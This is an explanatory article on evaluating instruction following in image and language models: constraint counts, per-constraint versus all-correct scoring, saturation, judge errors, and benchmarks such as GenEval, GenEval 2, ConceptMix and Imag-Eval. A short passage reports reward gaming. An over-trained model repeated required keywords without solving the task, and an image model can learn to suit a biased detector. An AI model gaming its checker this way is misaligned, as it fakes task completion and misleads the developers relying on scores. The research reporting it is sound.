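# How easy evaluation prompts hide instruction-following failures in image and language models

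## What makes an evaluation prompt easy, and what easy prompts can hide

To measure how well a text-to-image model or a language model follows instructions, researchers run it on an evaluation set, a fixed list of prompts that every model under comparison receives. Each prompt contains one or more constraints, which are requirements that can be checked separately, such as a colour, a count, a position or a word limit. A judge then decides which constraints the output meets. The judge can be a person, a short program, an object detector or another AI model.

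Some prompts specify much more than others. *GenEval 2* (2025), an evaluation set for image models by Kamath, Chang and colleagues, includes both "two metal toys" and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". An image model has to get three things right for the first prompt (the number, the material and the object) and ten for the second. Kamath and colleagues call these things atoms. An image with six flamingos fails the second prompt even if the sheep and the croissants are correct.

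Text prompts vary in difficulty in the same way. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about why the moon is visible during the day, to be answered in a table with two named columns. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives an example with four constraints. It asks for a short essay about renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight characters, includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and never uses the letter "e", which rules out "energy" and even "the".

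Scores on easy prompts alone, such as the metal toys, don't show whether a model can also draw the flamingos. They also don't show whether a training method that improved the toys improved the flamingos.

### Short, few, or familiar

A prompt can be easy because it is short, has few constraints, or has the kinds of constraints the model was trained on. Any of these can occur without the others.

Longer prompts often have more constraints, but the flamingo prompt has ten atoms in twelve words. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a set for testing judges, sorts 141 instructions into three groups. The "easy" ones average 39 words and 2.7 constraints, the "hard" ones 60 words and 6.5 constraints, and the "complex" ones 228 words but only 4.5 constraints. If a model did worse on the complex group than on the hard group, the number of constraints could not be the reason. Length can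 also cause failures by itself. The image models Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1-dev use a text encoder that cuts off its input at 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that encoder misses the end of a long description.

It is harder to tell from a prompt how familiar its constraints are to a model. The most popular evaluation set for precise instruction following in text is IFEval, from 2023, which uses 25 types of constraint. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built a second set, IFBench, from 58 types that IFEval does not contain, such as writing two declarative sentences for every question. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 305 IFEval prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, an average of about 1.5. In IFBench, 256 have one and 44 have two, an average of about 1.1.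 IFBench is therefore easier by count, but when it came out in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, while many models, some very small, scored above 80% on IFEval.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Overfitting probably explains a large part of the gap, but they also set out to include challenging constraints, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. One of their smaller experiments separates the two better. They trained a model on the same types of constraint as the test but with different numbers. For a limit on sentences, for instance, training used values between 20 and 40 and the test used values between 1 and 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test values did about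 as well as training on the matching range, and often better. So a constraint can be unfamiliar to a model that has seen the same wording with a different number.

### Two kinds of training

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text or images (pretraining), then shape its behaviour in further stages (post-training). Two kinds of post-training matter here, and they need separate treatment because the evidence about how far their gains carry over is different for each.

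Preference tuning starts from comparisons. People, or a model standing in for them, look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. In the older procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), developers fit a reward model to these choices. A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, r. The usual fitting method assumes that people prefer output A to output B with probability

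e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

When two outputs have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that each will be chosen half the time. When one output's reward is higher by one unit, it predicts that this output will be chosen 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the outputs in the region where the reward model is accurate. PickScore and HPSv2 are reward models of this kind for images.

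Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the model that would be best under the reward and the penalty together, and show that the reward can be calculated from that model's probabilities, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two outputs for the same prompt. An output's implied reward is then a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Training raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, and it adjusts the model most on pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Liu, Fang and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity to the fact that it needs less computation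 and trains more steadily.

Ordinary preference tuning, with or without a reward model, trains on judgments of whole outputs. A rater may pick the better-lit of two images without checking whether it shows the number of flamingos the prompt asked for.

Training on checkable rewards doesn't need the raters. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe for language models, calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether an output keeps to a word limit, and training makes passing outputs more likely. An object detector can do the checking for images. Pyatkin and colleagues use a reward that is a weighted sum over the constraints in the prompt, so meeting four of five gets a higher reward than meeting three.

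A checker's weakness is that it tests only what its programmer wrote it to test. Pyatkin and colleagues show one output from an over-trained model that was given a pricing problem about a flower shop, with four constraints on keywords, length and highlighting. The model kept repeating the required keywords and never attempted the problem. *LIFT* (2026) attributes this behaviour to the scoring, because neither IFEval nor IFBench scores the main task, which encourages models to ignore it when the same kind of checker supplies the reward.

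The two kinds of training can also be combined. *Tulu 3* applies DPO first and checkable rewards afterwards. Pyatkin and colleagues ran DPO on pairs that their checking programs had sorted into preferred and rejected, without human preference judgments. When a score changes, it helps to know both the training algorithm and the source of the training signal.

### Counting constraints and counting prompts

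Suppose an image gets everything in the flamingo prompt right except the number of flamingos. It scores nine out of ten if each atom is scored separately, but fails if all ten must be correct.

Per-constraint accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the outputs satisfy. All-correct accuracy is the share of prompts on which the output satisfies every constraint, so a single missed constraint fails the whole prompt. Jiang and colleagues call these the soft and hard satisfaction rates, and Kamath and colleagues use the terms atom-level and prompt-level. The two measures are equal on a prompt with one constraint.

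The difference between them grows quickly on longer prompts. If a model satisfies each constraint independently with probability p, it satisfies all k constraints with probability p^k. The table shows how two improvements in p change this probability.

| Constraints per prompt (k) | p from 0.95 to 0.98 | Gain in points | p from 0.60 to 0.70 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% to 98.0% | 3.0 | 60.0% to 70.0% | 10.0 |
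| 2 | 90.3% to 96.0% | 5.8 | 36.0% to 49.0% | 13.0 |
| 5 | 77.4% to 90.4% | 13.0 | 7.8% to 16.8% | 9.0 |
| 8 | 66.3% to 85.1% | 18.7 | 1.7% to 5.8% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 59.9% to 81.7% | 21.8 | 0.6% to 2.8% | 2.2 |

The improvement from 0.95 to 0.98 looks trivial on one-constraint prompts and large on ten-constraint prompts. The improvement from 0.60 to 0.70 looks good on one-constraint prompts but nearly vanishes at ten constraints, even though the model's gain on each constraint is the same. On prompts with k constraints, a small rise in the per-constraint success rate p changes the all-correct score by k × p^(k−1) times as much. Hard prompts therefore magnify a small gain when p is above k^(−1/(k−1)) and shrink it when p is below that threshold, which is 0.74 for eight constraints and 0.77 for ten.

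Easy prompts can therefore understate a gain as well as overstate it. A smaller gain in points on a hard set does not by itself show that the training failed to carry over to harder prompts. A rise from 1.7% to 5.8% is about four points, but it means the model completes more than three times as many prompts.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the same arithmetic to tasks with many steps. They calculate the number of steps at which a model's chance of a flawless run first falls below one half. By their formula, raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.95 to 0.98 increases this number from 14 to 35, while raising p from 0.60 to 0.70 leaves it at 2. They conclude that short tests can make progress appear to slow when its practical effect is growing.

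The scoring rule can change the apparent result even when the outputs stay the same. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) scored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models in two ways. When every digit had to be right, ability seemed to appear abruptly once models reached a certain size. They then rescored the same answers by how far each was from the correct string, and the improvement with size became smooth.

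The formula p^k assumes that constraints fail independently, which they may not. With a per-constraint rate of 95% on ten-constraint prompts, the all-correct score could be as low as 50%, if no output breaks more than one constraint, or as high as 95%, if all the failures fall in the same few outputs. Independence gives 60%. Vasileva found that failures in text are only weakly correlated, though p itself also tends to fall as constraints are added. For images, the formula is fairly accurate for the top model in Kamath and colleagues' human study. That model got 85.3% of atoms and 35.8% of prompts right, and averaging 0.853^k over GenEval 2's range of 3 to 10 atoms gives 38%.

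The formula does badly on averages over many models. Across Vasileva's 15 language models, outputs for eight-constraint prompts met about 41% of the constraints, and 5.7% of them met all eight. The formula gives 0.41^8, which is less than 0.1%. Strong models must account for part of the gap, because they produce most of the outputs that meet every constraint. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 2%, their average is 41%, but applying the formula to each model separately gives an average of about 8% of eight-constraint prompts fully met. The formula is best used for one model at a time, on constraints of roughly similar difficulty.

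### When an evaluation set stops separating models

An evaluation set is saturated when good models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, suppose model A scores 96% and model B scores 94% on 500 prompts with one constraint each. The standard error of a score s on n prompts is √(s(1−s)/n), and combining the errors of the two scores gives a standard error of 1.4 points for their difference. The gap would have to exceed 2.7 points to be significant at the 95% confidence level, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that A is better.

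Suppose both models are then tested on 500 prompts with ten constraints each. If their per-constraint rates hold up and failures are independent, A completes 66% of the prompts and B completes 54%. The 12.6-point gap exceeds the threshold of about 6 points, so the harder set shows a real difference between the models that the easy set was not sensitive enough to detect.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this idea into an index from 0 to 1, based on the gap between the best and fifth-best models. They are more cautious about sampling error, replacing n with its square root so that a few enormous sets do not dominate the results. If A and B were the first and fifth models, the one-constraint set would score 0.91, in their "very high" band, and the ten-constraint set would score 0.47, which they call moderate. Nearly half of the 60 text evaluation sets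 they examined were saturated. They point out that saturation can mean that models have solved the task, if the set was a valid test to begin with.

Hard prompt sets can fail to distinguish between weak models. On 200 ten-constraint prompts, a model with p = 0.60 would complete about one, and a model with p = 0.70 about six. A few lucky outputs could close that gap or double it. In arithmetic tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, small models seemed wholly unable to do the sums until a larger test showed them performing above chance. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for when top models have similar scores well below the maximum. Such a set has not been solved, and the similar scores do not show that the models are equally good.

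### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether a training gain carries over from easy prompts to hard ones takes at least four scores, because the same model must be tested on both kinds of prompt before and after the training. Comparing two different models is a poor substitute, since they usually differ in size, data and much else. *Tulu 3* is useful here because it reports scores for its models after the DPO stage and after the subsequent stage with checkable rewards.

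Even four scores can mislead if readers compare them in percentage points. Suppose training raises a model's score from 95% to 98% on one-constraint prompts and from 60% to 63% on ten-constraint prompts. Both scores rise by three points, but most of the gain per constraint did not carry over to the hard prompts. If the model meets each constraint independently, the tenth root of its hard-prompt score gives the implied accuracy per constraint. That accuracy rises only from 0.950 to 0.955, about a sixth of the improvement on the easy prompts. When a paper reports per-constraint accuracy directly, the comparison requires neither the root nor the independence assumption.

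A judge that is accurate enough for easy prompts may not be accurate enough for hard ones. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3% of satisfied constraints. It will fail 3% of perfect outputs on one-constraint prompts and, if its errors are independent, 26% on ten-constraint prompts.

Leniency in a judge is harder to notice. In Lee and colleagues' set, human annotators marked 555 of 653 constraints as satisfied, so a judge that always answered "yes" would agree with them 85% of the time overall, 92% on the easy group and 76% on the complex group. Lee and colleagues found that a judge with a strong overall score may still fail to reliably catch partly met or missed constraints, and those cases decide all-correct accuracy. Vasileva avoids AI judges and scores every constraint with a program, but the score then covers only what a program can verify, which excludes the quality of the essay on renewable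 energy.

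## GenEval and its harder successor

GenEval is one of the most popular tests of whether image models draw what a prompt asks for, and its prompts are easy. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) filled six templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions to get 553 prompts. The table gives an example from each category and its atom count, using the method GenEval 2 later introduced.

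| Category | Example, after "a photo of" | Prompts | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a dining table | 80 | 1 |
| Two objects | a bird and a skateboard | 99 | 2 |
| Counting | four handbags | 80 | 2 |
| Colours | a white teddy bear | 94 | 2 |
| Position | a dog right of a teddy bear | 100 | 3 |
| Two colours | a green bus and a purple microwave | 100 | 4 |

The prompts average about 2.4 atoms each. No prompt names more than two kinds of object, and the counting prompts never go above four. The objects come from the 80 categories of COCO, a collection of photographs that researchers use to train object detectors.

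GenEval's judge is a detector of that sort, which finds and outlines the objects in an image. On a counting prompt, the number of confident detections must match the prompt. On a position prompt, a program compares the centres of the two objects and requires a minimum gap between them. On a colour prompt, the program crops the image to the object, paints the background grey and passes the result to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP then picks the closest of ten colours. An image fails if any element is wrong, so GenEval measures all-correct accuracy.

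GenEval was a hard test in 2023. The best model, IF-XL, got 61% overall, 35% on the two-colour prompts and 13% on positions. The judge was fairly good for its time. It agreed with human annotators on 83% of 1,200 images, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88%.

### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues revisited GenEval two years later and had people judge images from eight models released from 2022 to 2025. Six of the models also generated images for every prompt a second time with prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the prompt before it reaches the image model. Three annotators judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

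| Model | Judge, original prompts | People, original prompts | Judge, rewritten | People, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 82.5% | 92.8% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
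| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 82.1% | 96.7% |

Human raters scored the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, at 96.7%, while the automatic judge scored the same images at 82.1%, a gap of 14.6 points. Without prompt rewriting, the gap was 17.7 points.

The automatic judge's errors lowered scores and hid the saturation of the prompts, whereas the usual worry is that a judge inflates scores by passing bad outputs. In 2025 the best automatic score was 87.2%, which suggested that models still had 13 points to gain. Human annotators scored the four best models between 94.8% and 96.7%, which left only 3 to 5 points. Those human scores are too close together for 553 prompts to separate the models, but the automatic scores spread the same four over 7.6 points and put Gemini third. Papers at the time were reporting gains of 2 or 3 points on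 GenEval, much less than the judge's error.

Kamath and colleagues trace the errors to the detector's training photographs. Bagel drew a correct image for "toothbrush above a bus", but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms and hands, while things in the sky tend to be birds. The position rule can also fail correct images, such as one of a suitcase under a table, because the two objects overlap. *Echo-4o* (2025) had reported a similar fault with colours a few months before the audit, finding that the judge often rejected correct images of a "green hotdog".

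The two human studies give different starting points for measuring the judge's drift. Ghosh and colleagues reported a human score of 57% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, against 50% from the judge, and 72% against 61% for IF-XL. That would make the judge 7 to 11 points too strict at the start. In the audit, the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 42.5%, slightly below the judge's. Annotators answered different questions in the two studies, and the earlier study covered only 100 of the prompts, so the exact starting point is unclear. The trend is more certain because annotators in the audit answered the same question for every model, and the gap between human and judge scores grew from −2.4 points for the oldest model to 17.7 for the newest.

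The gap probably did not close afterwards. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the later Qwen-Image-2512 on GenEval. The detector gave it 74.7%, while a Gemini judge found that it satisfied 95.3% of the individual constraints. If constraints failed independently at that rate, about 90% of the images would be fully correct on prompts this short. A biased detector does more harm when developers also use it as the training reward, because the image model can then learn to suit the detector.

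### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues responded with GenEval 2, a harder set of 800 prompts, with 100 at each atomicity from 3 to 10. The prompts still come from templates, with one to three kinds of object each, but the vocabulary is wider. Half of the 40 objects are outside COCO. Prompts can specify materials and patterns as well as colours, such as plastic cows or a spotted umbrella. Counts run from two to seven. The positions now include "in front of" and "behind", and there are three verbs ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over").

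GenEval 2 is also stricter about the number of objects. GenEval accepts three books and two laptops for "a photo of a book and a laptop", because it sets an upper limit only in the counting prompts. In GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues don't count the word "a" toward a prompt's atomicity, but they still check that the model drew only one of the object.

For the human study, annotators checked half of the set, marking each part of the prompt as right or wrong on a checklist. Only one person labelled each image, whereas the audit used three annotators, but in a pilot on 200 items three annotators had agreed unanimously 91% of the time.

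Qwen-Image with rewriting scored highest on both measures, at 85.3% per-constraint accuracy and 35.8% all-correct accuracy. Gemini followed at 84.4% and 32.3%. Rewriting helped some models a lot, nearly doubling Flux.1-dev's all-correct score from 15.3% to 29.5%, even though one of that model's text encoders cuts off long prompts. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer commercial ones may well do better.

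The all-correct scores fall steeply as prompts get longer. The next table shows the two best models without rewriting.

| Atomicity | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen-Image | 58% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 2% |

Each cell is based on only 50 prompts, so the small rises from seven to eight atoms are not meaningful. Gemini's 4% score at ten atoms corresponds to two images.

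Some kinds of atom fail much more often than others. Averaged over Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, objects were correct 95% of the time, attributes 80%, verbs 65%, counts 63% and positions 55%. The pattern varies by model. Gemini got 87% of verbs right but only 70% of counts, while Qwen-Image's weakest skill was position, at 60%.

### Scoring the atoms automatically

Paying annotators to evaluate every new model is impractical, so GenEval 2 includes an automatic score, Soft-TIFA. It asks a vision-language model one question about the image for each atom and scores the atom by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates per-constraint accuracy. Their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n probabilities) is meant to track all-correct accuracy, because one very low value pulls it down sharply.

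Kamath and colleagues work through an image that Flux.1-dev drew for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The prompt has seven atoms:

| Question | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| How many bicycles are in the image? (four) | 0.00000008 |
| What color are the bicycles? (white) | 0.99 |
| Are there any bicycles? | 0.99 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | 0.99 |
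| How many cows are in the image? (three) | 0.00000005 |
| Are the cows plastic? | 0.99 |
| Are there any cows? | 0.99 |

Five of the seven probabilities are 0.99 and the other two are close to zero, so the arithmetic mean is about (5 × 0.99) / 7 = 0.71, which matches the image getting five of seven atoms right. The product of the seven probabilities is about 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the geometric mean, which is the seventh root of that product, is 0.009, which matches the image failing as a whole.

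The score came out so low because the vision-language model gave both wrong counts a very low probability of being correct. If it had given a single wrong count a probability of 0.01 and everything else 0.99, the geometric mean would be 0.51, although a person would still fail the image. This probably helps explain why the geometric mean is higher than the human all-correct score for all eight models. Gemini, for example, gets 44.6 from Soft-TIFA and 31.0% from people, both without rewriting. The arithmetic mean is closer to its human counterpart, at 82.8 against 84.4%. So a geometric mean of 45 on GenEval 2 does not mean that 45% of the images are correct, and the bias now makes the models look better than they are.

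The geometric mean is better at ranking images than at estimating the share of correct ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect image, it ranks the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, an older method that asks a single question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues also repeated the comparison with vision-language models of different ages. VQAScore did worse on image models newer than its vision-language model, while Soft-TIFA held up better, though they do not promise this will last. Verbs are already a weak point, with an automatic score of 31% compared with 65% from people.

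Counting also calls for care with such judges. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) compared automatic and human scores on counting tasks involving fine object details. The automatic score reversed the human ranking of two image models in 11 of 140 comparisons. A narrower measure of counting accuracy, restricted to images that people had accepted as valid, reversed it in 56. On one group of 600 images, GPT-5.5 gave scores 4 points lower than the human annotators did, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave scores 12.5 points lower, so modern judges can also be too strict. A second judge is one simple safeguard. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official model and an unrelated model that answers the same questions.

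### Adding concepts one at a time

GenEval 2 changed both prompt length and the kinds of atom at once, so its low scores are hard to interpret. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier prompt set, comes closer to changing length alone. It starts with one random object and adds k further concepts from eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relations. GPT-4o turns the list into a natural-sounding prompt, writes one yes/no question per concept and answers the questions about the finished image, so an image for k = 7 has to pass eight checks. The researchers left out concepts that were hard for image models even alone, such as the number six.

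Princeton University's *A Compositional Benchmark for Evaluating Text-to-Image Models* tested eight models on 300 prompts at each k. DALL-E 3 did best, but its all-correct accuracy fell from 83% at k = 1 to 8% at k = 7. The other seven models scored 1% or 0% at k = 7, according to the benchmark's leaderboard.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also report the share of individual concepts that came out right, so readers can check the p^k arithmetic directly. In the next table, the fourth column raises DALL-E 3's per-concept accuracy at each k to the power of the number of checks. The last column repeats the calculation with accuracy held at its k = 1 level of 0.92.

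| k (checks) | Per-concept accuracy | All-correct, measured | All-correct, from that row's accuracy | All-correct, if accuracy stayed at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2) | 0.92 | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 (3) | 0.85 | 61% | 61% | 78% |
| 3 (4) | 0.83 | 50% | 47% | 72% |
| 4 (5) | 0.76 | 27% | 25% | 66% |
| 5 (6) | 0.75 | 17% | 18% | 61% |
| 6 (7) | 0.72 | 11% | 10% | 56% |
| 7 (8) | 0.71 | 8% | 6% | 51% |

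The fit is never off by more than three points, and it separates two causes of the drop in DALL-E 3's score. Having more concepts in each prompt would alone have lowered the score from 83% to about 51%. The rest of the drop, to 8%, comes from per-concept accuracy falling from 0.92 to 0.71.

Part of that drop could come from the change in the mix of concepts. Every prompt starts with an object, so objects, which are easy, make up more than 60% of the checks at k = 1 but only about a third at k = 7. This can't be the main reason, because even if DALL-E 3 never missed an object at either length, the change in mix would only lower its per-concept accuracy to about 0.86. The remaining decline suggests that the same concept is harder to draw when the prompt contains more concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. In a sample of captions from LAION-5B, a popular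 training set, the average caption had fewer than three of the eight categories and none had more than six. That is consistent with their explanation, but they did not test it by training a model on richer captions.

Scores fell steeply under every judge, including the human annotators, but the exact percentages depend on the judge. When a different vision-language model, DeepSeek-VL, graded the images, DALL-E 3's score fell from 90% to 18%. GPT-4o's grades matched those of the majority of human annotators 96% of the time at k = 1 but only 64% of the time at k = 5, on 25 images each.

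### How much of GenEval 2's drop comes from length

The two headline figures, 96.7% on GenEval and 35.8% on GenEval 2, belong to different models. Gemini fell from 96.7% to 32.3%, and Qwen-Image from 94.8% to 35.8%, all with rewriting and human judges. The arithmetic does not support attributing these drops to the number of atoms, even though p^k shrinks quickly as k grows.

With GenEval's mix of one to four atoms, a score of 96.7% implies that Gemini got about 98.6% of atoms right. Its measured rate on GenEval 2 was 84.4%. Combining each rate with each set's prompt lengths gives four cases:

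| | GenEval's prompt lengths | GenEval 2's prompt lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 98.6% of atoms right | 96.7% (measured) | 91% |
| 84.4% of atoms right | 68% | 32.3% (measured) |

Gemini lost 64 points between GenEval and GenEval 2, which has longer prompts and harder atoms. Longer prompts alone would have lowered its score by about 6 points, and harder atoms alone by about 29. The combined loss is larger because the two changes multiply. A model that misses one atom in six still gets most two-atom prompts entirely right, but few ten-atom ones. For Qwen-Image, which lost 59 points, the same calculation gives a loss of 9 points from length alone and 25 from difficulty alone. Adding atoms therefore lowers scores a great deal only when the model already misses a fair share of them.

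These figures assume that failures are independent, which seems accurate enough here, since the formula predicts 36% for Gemini on GenEval 2 and the measured score is 32.3%. Counting the checks on the word "a" lowers the 91% in the table only to 90%. With those included, Wu, Xing and colleagues give a total of 6,012 checks for the 800 prompts, or 7.5 per prompt instead of 6.5.

Using a checklist instead of the GenEval audit's single yes/no question probably didn't make the test much stricter. Annotators in the ConceptMix study answered both kinds of question about the same images. In 4.5% of cases they accepted the image as a whole even though their answers on the details implied a failure, and in 4.9% the reverse happened.

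The lower rate per atom could itself be an effect of prompt length, as it was for DALL-E 3. The shortest prompts in GenEval 2 are a good test of this because they have three atoms, no more than GenEval's position prompts. Based on its GenEval score without rewriting, Gemini should have completed about 91% of the three-atom prompts, but it completed 58%. With 50 prompts the margin of error is about 14 points, so the shortfall is real, and length can hardly be the cause. Length does seem to reduce accuracy further in longer prompts. Taking the kth root of Gemini's scores gives a per-atom accuracy of about 0.85 for prompts with three to six atoms and 0.78 for those with seven to ten.

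Most of the added difficulty seems to come from counts and relations. For a seven-atom prompt like the one with the bicycles and cows, Gemini's accuracy on each skill implies a 28% chance of getting everything right. Perfect counting would raise that to 57%, and perfect counting and positioning to 82%. Unusual combinations seem less important, since GenEval also paired objects at random, such as a toothbrush above a bus, and Gemini still drew 99% of the objects and 91% of the attributes in GenEval 2.

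Counting may have got worse because the numbers are larger or because the counted objects now come with materials, positions and other objects. These explanations are hard to separate because the breakdown by skill groups all counts from two to seven together. Testing them separately would require prompts for seven plain flamingos and prompts for three purple flamingos behind a sheep.

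## Long prompts against prompts with many constraints

Prompts with more constraints are usually longer too. If an image model does worse on them, the cause may be the extra constraints or the length of the text, and the two problems need different fixes. A model that can't process text past a certain word needs a better text encoder. But if it can't draw five matching objects, it will fail even when the prompt is short.

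### The same request in two lengths

One way to isolate the effect of length is to make a prompt longer without asking for anything more. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TIIF-Bench* with 5,000 prompts in short and long pairs. GPT-4o wrote the long versions and was instructed to enrich the language without adding objects or events. For example, "The birds are more numerous than the fish" grew from 8 words to 38, with dawn light on the birds' feathers and the fish gliding under rippling water.

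A judge model then answers yes/no questions about the core request, and the score is mostly the share of answers that match the expected ones. This is a form of per-constraint accuracy, so a longer prompt doesn't automatically lower the score. The table shows the scores of six open models on the whole set, under two judges.

| Model | GPT-4o judge, short | GPT-4o judge, long | Qwen2.5-VL judge, short | Qwen2.5-VL judge, long |
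|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2 | 46.3 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.7 |
| PixArt-alpha | 45.8 | 51.1 | 45.6 | 51.1 |
| Flux.1-dev | 63.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.4 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 69.6 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| LightGen | 52.8 | 46.3 | 52.7 | 47.5 |

Prompt length had no consistent effect. Wei and colleagues report scores for 16 open models on the whole prompt set, with GPT-4o as the judge. Eight models scored higher on the long versions and eight scored lower, for an average gain of 0.8 points. Flux.1-dev's gain disappears under the second judge, but the larger gains of Playground v2 and PixArt-alpha remain.

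Wei and colleagues tested the commercial models on only a tenth of the prompts. GPT-4o's image generator scored 89.2 on short prompts and 88.3 on long ones, while DALL-E 3 fell from 75.0 to 70.8. They conclude that stronger models are less sensitive to prompt length, but there are exceptions among the 16 open models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the best short-prompt score of that group and lost 4.6 points on long prompts, while LlamaGen had the worst and lost only 0.6.

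Wei and colleagues plausibly suggest that some of the gains arose because PixArt-alpha and the Playground models can't produce many styles from the name alone, so a description of what the style looks like helps them. PixArt-alpha's style score rose from 66 to 86. This can't be the only reason, because Playground v2 also gained 10 points on basic prompts about attributes, positions and simple reasoning. Detailed descriptions may also be closer to these models' training captions than an eight-word sentence is, but the experiment did not test that. Prompt rewriting also raised the human scores of all six models in the GenEval audit, which is further evidence that longer prompts are not always harder.

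### Measuring load separately from length

Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026), in *Imag-Eval*, designed their evaluation set to test what happens when the number of constraints changes and the prompt length stays the same, which the TIIF-Bench pairs can't show. They drew objects at random from the COCO categories, combined them with rules about count, colour, size, position, emotion and written text, and had GPT-5 turn each combination into a natural description. This produced 1,140 prompts with 8,842 rules, or almost eight rules per prompt. Six image models generated the images and 14 people annotated them, with three annotators for each model's images.

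They define the compositional load of a prompt as

CL = I + E + T + C + Si + Sp.

I is the number of object instances, E the number of emotions and T the number of written texts. C, Si and Sp are the numbers of colour, size and spatial constraints, with each constraint weighted by the number of instances it applies to.

One of their prompts describes a yellow parking meter, a pink bear, a surprised person and a sign that reads "Pink Bear Ahead". It has three instances (the meter, the bear and the person), one emotion, one text and two colours, so its load is 7, or 8 if the sign counts as an instance. Asking for three pink bears instead of one would hardly lengthen the prompt, but it would raise the load by four, because each of the two extra bears adds an instance and a colour.

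"Seven purple flamingos" has three atoms under GenEval 2's atomicity measure, but its load is 14. Seven flamingos give the model more chances to make a mistake than two do, and load measures this added difficulty while atomicity does not.

In the full set, prompts with more constraints also tend to be longer. Easy prompts average 69 tokens, medium ones 90 and hard ones 109. To separate the effects of length and constraints, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque selected only prompts with 50 to 77 tokens, about 100 prompts from each difficulty level. These average 65, 63 and 67 tokens for easy, medium and hard, with similar numbers of nouns and prepositions. Accuracy on most skills still fell from easy to hard.

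They also ran a regression that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the other constant. The coefficients are standardized, so −0.36 means that when load rises by one standard deviation, accuracy falls by 0.36 standard deviations.

| Skill | Compositional load | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Spatial relations | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Relative size | −0.19 | +0.04 |
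| Colour | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Written text (error rate, so higher is worse) | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Emotion | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Cohesiveness | +0.02 | +0.07 |

The effect of load is statistically significant in the first five rows, and the effect of length is significant in the last three. Performance on counting, position, size and colour therefore depends on the number of things to draw, but apparently not on the number of words.

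Emotion is the exception, because a longer prompt makes the model more likely to get it wrong but a higher load does not. This may be because each emotion belongs to a single person, so extra objects elsewhere in the scene don't make the face harder to draw, but extra text can make the model miss the phrase describing the emotion. Cohesiveness, which means the image has no missing limbs, floating objects or similar faults, improved slightly with prompt length.

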